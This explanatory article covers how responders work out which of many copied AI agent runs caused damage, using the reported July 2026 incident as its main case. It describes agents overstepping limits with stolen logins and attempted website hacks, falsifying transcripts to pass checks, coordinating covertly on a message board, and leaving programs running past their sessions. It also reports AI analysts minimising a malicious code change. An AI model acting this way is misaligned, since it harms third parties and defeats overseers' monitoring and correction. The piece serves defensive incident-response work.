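odds after reading the text = odds before × Pr[text | writer A] / Pr[text | writer B]

If A and B are different models, each word in a message may slightly favor one of them. If a word provides 0.05 bits of evidence on average, a 200-word message provides about 10 bits, which is enough to be fairly confident which one wrote it.

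Suppose A and B are run 12 and run 51, two copies of one model with the same instructions, task and inputs. They may write different messages, because models choose their words partly at random, but any given message was as likely to come from one run as from the other. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, and even a long text gives the responder no evidence about which run wrote it.

Copies are easier to tell apart when their circumstances differ. Nian and colleagues also tested a method that compares each passage with a profile of each agent. Although all the agents used the same model, the method assigned 73% to 77% of unmarked tokens to the correct agent. The agents had different roles in conversations designed to test whether private information would leak, so they probably wrote about different things. If 200 copies were working on one ticket, their profiles would be nearly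 identical.

A reader can also identify a run that mentions something only it has read. This is evidence of the run's inputs, not its style, and it no longer distinguishes the run once the run shares what it knows. The July agents shared a great deal. Some that had the same task formed teams with what they called their "exact duplicates". PHASEONE10841's successor, which also had the same task, chose a handle to distinguish itself from PHASEONE10841. The handle was more useful than any writing habit, but another agent could have used it too. METR did not have to rely on handles or writing habits, because it could look for the recorded action that had posted each message.

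### How far outsiders can get

Investigators outside the operator's company usually have neither transcripts nor keys. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has tried to reconstruct agents' activity from records on the public internet. Its *Incident Investigations* lists five reports from September and October 2026, which show that an outsider can sometimes infer an agent's task or model but may not be able to establish who was running the agent.

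In the earliest of these reports, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the records of a web security service that scans pages on request. Agents had used the service to get around limits on their internet access. The researchers found about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents, and graded the evidence by how confident they were. They linked at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI.

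A week later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had also used to fetch pages. They found failed attempts to hack a US Department of Education website and Library and Archives Canada. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), agents sent the Education Department's site more than 200,000 requests on June 17. The data the agents wanted seemed to match a question about school counselors in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark.

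That is a specific guess at the agents' task, but it doesn't identify the operator, because a company can test its agents on another company's benchmark. Transluce said it did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", although the tactics were consistent with activity previously attributed to the company.

In October, volunteers working with Transluce identified the models in one case, in which agents using several models from MiniMax, GLM and Grok had tried to get around website restrictions during benchmark runs. The runs were public, which probably made the models easier to identify. In two other cases, the volunteers couldn't identify the model or the operator. One involved searches of five historical newspaper archives, and the other involved a question from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam about a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner.

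In the Garner case, the volunteers could distinguish two workflows, one of which had split its code across 42 web addresses. They could not identify who was behind either, and each could have come from one run or several. But the 42 addresses are distinctive enough that the operator, if it kept transcripts, could probably search for them and find the run or runs responsible for that workflow.

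## How responders name the wrong instance under time pressure

METR could trace nearly every message it sampled because it had almost complete transcripts, but it received most of them about a month after the attack. In the first hour after a table disappears, a responder has a few logs, a list of runs that may be incomplete, and colleagues who want to know which run to stop. Advocates of identity and of provenance disagree about what the responder should check first. Looking up a credential and revoking it takes only minutes, which is a reason to start with identity. But the credential may be shared or stolen, and checking a launch record takes only a little longer.

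### Five errors and how they happen

Responders often see the account name first in a log entry, so they can easily mistake the credential's owner for the actor. When the July agents used leaked Hugging Face logins, their requests appeared under the names of people who had nothing to do with the attack. METR describes an agent that chose one stolen login over others because the account looked more established, which made a dataset's owner more likely to grant it access. Checking which runs could have used a credential is safer than relying on the name attached to it.

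Responders can also mistake the nearest event in time for the cause. They start at the moment of the damage and check what happened around then, and on a busy system there is always other activity nearby. If each of 200 runs acts once every 30 seconds, about 13 actions will fall in the two seconds before a deletion.

The July agents made this error. Trip-wire alerts were meant to show that the test's scorer had opened a file, but agents set off several early ones by opening the file themselves, and had to apologize. When containers began resetting, agents blamed memory errors until others reported resets without heavy memory use. One agent predicted the next wave of resets from the gap between two earlier waves, but no wave came then. One of METR's searches found a falsified transcript entry that seemed to predate the message board, and METR now thinks that the time, the order of the transcript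 or the finding itself was wrong.

A third error is to mistake the executor of an action for its originator. METR traced one message to a background program that posted to the board whenever somebody used *tar*, a common tool for bundling files. An agent had started the program many hours earlier, and the message appeared about three and a half hours after that agent's transcript ended. A responder could reasonably name the program, the agent that started it, or whoever used tar as the sender.

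Self-chosen handles cause a fourth error because they look like identities. On June 26, agents created an Artifactory administrator account called minizfe78. In July, agents called JANFE78, FEBFE78B and MAR6FE78 used the message board. A responder in a hurry could easily link them to the June account, but their runs probably started at least eleven days after it was created, so they probably didn't create it. The shared "fe78" may come from a task or a piece of software, since agents often based their handles on their tasks.

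Finally, people tend to stop searching once they find one run that fits, so they miss any others. An agent called GSTX[big] (METR replaced part of its name) announced a working method for falsifying transcripts, and many others copied it. Anyone reading the board would have credited GSTX[big] with the first success. METR found at least three other agents that seem to have succeeded earlier, although its time estimates could be wrong. One of them stopped running about 22 seconds after its success, probably because it had crashed its own system.

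### Why a good clue usually points to the wrong run

Suppose that exactly one of the 200 runs deleted the table, and that the responder has a clue, such as a recent listing of the database's tables, that appears in 95% of responsible runs and 5% of innocent ones. Run 51 shows the clue, but about 10 of the 199 innocent runs should show it too. If all the runs were equally likely to be responsible before the responder checked for the clue, run 51 is now only about 9% likely to be responsible. A responder in a hurry can mistake the 95% for that probability.

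But about 10 of the 199 innocent runs also show it. The probability that a run with the clue is responsible is

p = 0.95 / (0.95 + 199 × 0.05) = 8.7%

A responder who names run 51 will therefore be wrong more than nine times out of ten. A second clue of the same strength, if it is independent of the first, raises the probability to

p = 0.95² / (0.95² + 199 × 0.05²) = 64%

A third would raise it to 97%. These figures assume that the clues are independent, which they often aren't when copies share a task. Suppose the first clue is that a run was working on the migration ticket, and the second is that it had listed the tables. Overall, 5% of innocent runs listed the tables, but 60% of those on the ticket did, because the work required it. The second clue then raises the probability only from 8.7% to 13%. If every run on the ticket had listed the tables, the second clue would add nothing.

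Each clue is more useful when reliable records have already excluded some runs. If launch and connection records have reduced the candidates to eight, a run that matches one clue has a 73% probability of being the responsible one, provided that the clue still appears in only 5% of the remaining innocent runs.

Searches for rare behavior also return many false positives. METR's search for agents that considered alerting a human produced ten hits in about 1,300 transcripts, and only three to six were real. A search for messages sent by the agents' trip-wires found 351, and METR expects most of them were false positives.

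A high base rate has the opposite effect. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the July message board took part in the attack. If a clue of the same strength had existed there, an agent on the board that showed it would have had a 96% chance of being a participant. In that situation, the responder is unlikely to accuse an innocent run but very likely to miss other guilty ones.

The arithmetic also assumes that the responsible run is on the list. Hugging Face's first two guesses about the attacker's model both missed the real explanation, which was a developer testing its own model with the safeguards turned off. Better evidence for either guess would only have made the company more confident in a wrong answer. For the deleted table, the list should include an employee with the service password and a run that nobody recorded.

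### How the first theory shapes the search

A theory can also affect which evidence people notice. In a 2021 experiment, Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror gave 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries the same evidence file from a computer. Some examiners received only basic information about the case. Others also read something that suggested that the suspect was guilty, such as a confession or a motive, or that the suspect had been framed.

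Examiners who had reason to think the suspect was innocent recorded the fewest relevant traces, while those who knew of a possible motive recorded the most. Even examiners with the same background information often disagreed about what they had found and what it meant. With only about 13 people in each group, the experiment can't measure the size of the effect precisely, but it suggests that naming a suspect run before the search begins is risky.

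One remedy is to have a second responder examine the logs without knowing which run the first one suspects. The first responder can replace the run numbers with random labels, which takes a short script and a few minutes.

A theory can also go wrong because information doesn't reach the people who need it, as happened early in OpenAI's response. OpenAI reports that an internal team saw an agent using a message board around May 26, a month before the on-call responders found one. The leaders of incident response still didn't know about it in early July.

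In August, WIRED quoted a post about that period by OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point" and that the "investigative thesis of that day is wildly different from what we know now". The quoted post does not include the thesis. OpenAI removed the shared credential and blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory. These repairs would have made sense if separate agents had each been abusing a weak server, but they did much less to stop agents that could teach each other new ways to get in.

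METR at first took "PHASEONE" for a phase of a project, then learned that it was an agent's name. The agents' messages are strings of capitals joined by underscores, so names and ordinary words look alike. The misreading made one run's instructions look like the whole group's plan. A responder could just as easily take an ordinary word for a name, because one agent in the attack was called CURRENT, and another agent asked for a "current status" in one of its messages.

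METR didn't correct this mistake or settle its doubts about handles until its third visit, more than two weeks after starting work. On that visit it also first learned that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. A responder with one hour should expect to make similar mistakes and write down which findings are still guesses.

### When AI analysts do the searching

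AI analysts can read logs much faster than people. Hugging Face says its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days on site, and its AI analysts, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote well over a thousand pages.

They also made serious errors. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An open-ended search for interesting behavior produced many false claims, along with some useful examples of conflict between agents.

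METR also found that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One analyst reviewed the agent that had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless title. The analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second analyst to review the case, and that analyst said the first might have *overstated* the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the owner of the code might have approved it too.

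The second analyst was probably not an independent check, because two copies of a model that read the same transcript are likely to misread it in the same way. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than the second clue in the calculation above. A different model or a person would be a better check. METR saw no sign that its analysts had lied, but it could not rule this out, and the transcripts they read were full of agents helping each other break rules.

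METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people could not have done the work in the time available. In the first hour, an AI analyst is most useful for finding log entries for a person to check. It should give the location of every entry it relies on, because a responder can check a line number much faster than a summary.

### Traces that point to somebody else

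Attackers sometimes plant evidence to incriminate another group. Investigators call this a *false flag*. In February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Researchers found that it resembled tools used by hackers from several countries, and the early suspects were North Korea, China and Russia.

The strongest clue in Olympic Destroyer falsely pointed to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools add a small block of data to each program they build, which records the versions of the tools. In part of Olympic Destroyer, this block exactly matched one from malware by Lazarus, a North Korean group. The security company Kaspersky then found that the program had been built with newer tools than the block described. Somebody had copied the block from the Lazarus malware. In 2020, US prosecutors charged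 officers of Russia's military intelligence agency with the Olympic Destroyer attack.

The exact match was misleading because the matching data was easy to copy. Kaspersky found the forgery by checking the data against something harder to fake. For the deleted table, the machine's record of which container opened the connection is much harder to fake than a "run 51" comment in the delete command, unless an agent controls the machine.

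Copies of an agent can unintentionally leave misleading traces. If run 12 writes its own handle into a script and posts the script on a message board, the handle may turn up in damage done by dozens of other runs that use the script. Hugging Face reported having to separate real damage from "decoy activity", but it is unclear whether the July agents intended any of their activity as a decoy. METR found that they were mostly trying to get past automated checks, and found little sign that they tried to mislead human investigators.

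### Stopping runs before naming one

A responder doesn't have to name the responsible run before stopping it. Let H be the cost of the further damage that the responsible run will do if it continues, c the cost of stopping one run, and p the probability that the main suspect is responsible. Stopping only the suspect has an expected cost of c + (1 − p)H, and stopping all 200 runs costs 200c. Stopping all of them is therefore cheaper when

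(1 − p)H > 199c

With one clue, p is 8.7%, and stopping everything is cheaper when H exceeds about 218c. With two independent clues, p is 64% and the threshold rises to about 560c. If interrupting a run costs $20, these thresholds are about $4,400 and $11,200. Losing another production table could easily cost more than that.

But the responder can also stop every run that shows the clue. The table compares the options after one clue, when H is 218c:

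| Runs stopped | Chance that the responsible run continues | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 218c |
| One run with the clue | 91% | 200c |
| All of the roughly 11 runs with the clue | 5% | About 22c |
| All 200 | 0% | 200c |

Stopping the whole group costs about a ninth as much as stopping one run or stopping everything. In general, stopping a run makes sense if its probability of being responsible, multiplied by H, is greater than c. A run with the clue meets this condition if H is above about 11.5c, or $230. A run without the clue still has about a 1 in 3,800 chance of being responsible, so stopping those runs as well makes sense only if H is above about 3,800c, or $76,000.

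The calculation assumes that exactly one run is responsible, that it is on the list, and that stopping it ends the damage. It also assumes that every run costs the same to stop and that stopping a run destroys no evidence. Most of these assumptions failed in the July attack, because hundreds of runs took part and others could continue a stopped run's work. In such a case, stopping one suspect achieves almost nothing, and stopping everything is better if it would prevent more than about 199c of damage.

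Pausing a run is usually much cheaper than terminating it, since a paused run can resume. If a short pause costs $1 instead of $20, pausing all 200 runs makes sense when H is above about $3,800. Pausing them is a better use of a responder's time than arguing over whether the main suspect is 30% or 60% likely to be the right instance.

OpenAI has adopted a similar rule. Its most severe alerts about an agent's reasoning now page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to terminate evaluations when nobody answers. The rule doesn't require anyone to identify a run first, so a covered alert on June 27 would have led responders to pause the evaluation.

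### What to save first

If the deletions are continuing, the responder should first withdraw the shared account's permission to delete tables. This takes seconds and leaves the runs and their records intact. Before terminating anything, the responder should save the evidence that would disappear. Guidelines that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2002 recommend starting with whatever will vanish soonest:

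- The memory and running programs of each candidate run, which may include its private key and background programs it started.
- Each machine's list of open connections, and the difference between its clock and the database's.
- Transcripts up to the latest action, including the text currently in the model's context.
- Files, caches and message boards that the runs shared, in the state they were in before anyone cleaned them.
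- Launch, gateway, proxy and database logs, especially any that the system will soon overwrite.

Pausing a container keeps its memory available for copying, while terminating it usually doesn't. However, pausing won't stop jobs that the run scheduled on other machines. Other agents may also notice the pause. One July agent set up regular posts to the board so that others could tell when its container had reset. Pausing that agent would also have stopped the posts, so it is better to pause related runs together.

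OpenAI's response in July shows why responders should copy files before deleting them. The company preserved the files in the agents' outside staging account as part of removing them. If it had only deleted them, it would have lost the Hugging Face logins that helped connect the two companies' investigations.

Responders should also store the run's identifier with every excerpt they copy. METR quotes an agent worrying about a false alarm it had caused, but METR lost track of which agent this was and could not look it up after leaving OpenAI's premises.

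### The first hour

A responder investigating the deleted table could work in this order. The times are rough estimates, and a company with good records might finish much sooner.

| Minutes | Step | Confidence it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Read the database's own log for the command, time, account and address | High about what happened, low about which run did it |
| 5–10 | Withdraw the account's delete permission and pause the runs that could have used it | High that deletions through this account have stopped, none about which run was responsible |
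| 10–20 | Save short-lived evidence | None yet, but the later steps depend on it |
| 20–30 | Look up the run identifier in the gateway log, or the run's key in the launch records | High about the executor if agents couldn't alter the gateway or use each other's keys, otherwise moderate |
| 30–40 | Compare connection and launch records, correcting for clock differences | High for ruling runs out, and for naming one if only one remains |
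| 40–50 | Compare tasks and other clues | Low: 8.7% for one clue among 200 runs, 64% for two independent clues |
| 50–60 | Search the remaining transcripts for the command, and look for a second run | Moderate from a transcript alone, high if the database and gateway logs agree with it |

Credentials are the most useful evidence in the first ten minutes because they show what access to withdraw. A separate key and a gateway's identifier work about equally well for naming a run, since both take one lookup and depend on a launch record that the agents couldn't change. If the company has neither, connection records are the next most useful evidence, followed by tasks.

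The responder should not try to determine who originated the action within the hour. Input lineage takes longer to trace, and a responder who answers quickly is likely to name whichever document or message they opened first. A useful report at the end of the hour might read: "The gateway and database logs both show that the delete command came through run 86's connection. We have paused all eight runs on the migration ticket. We don't yet know why run 86 sent the command or whether another run was involved."
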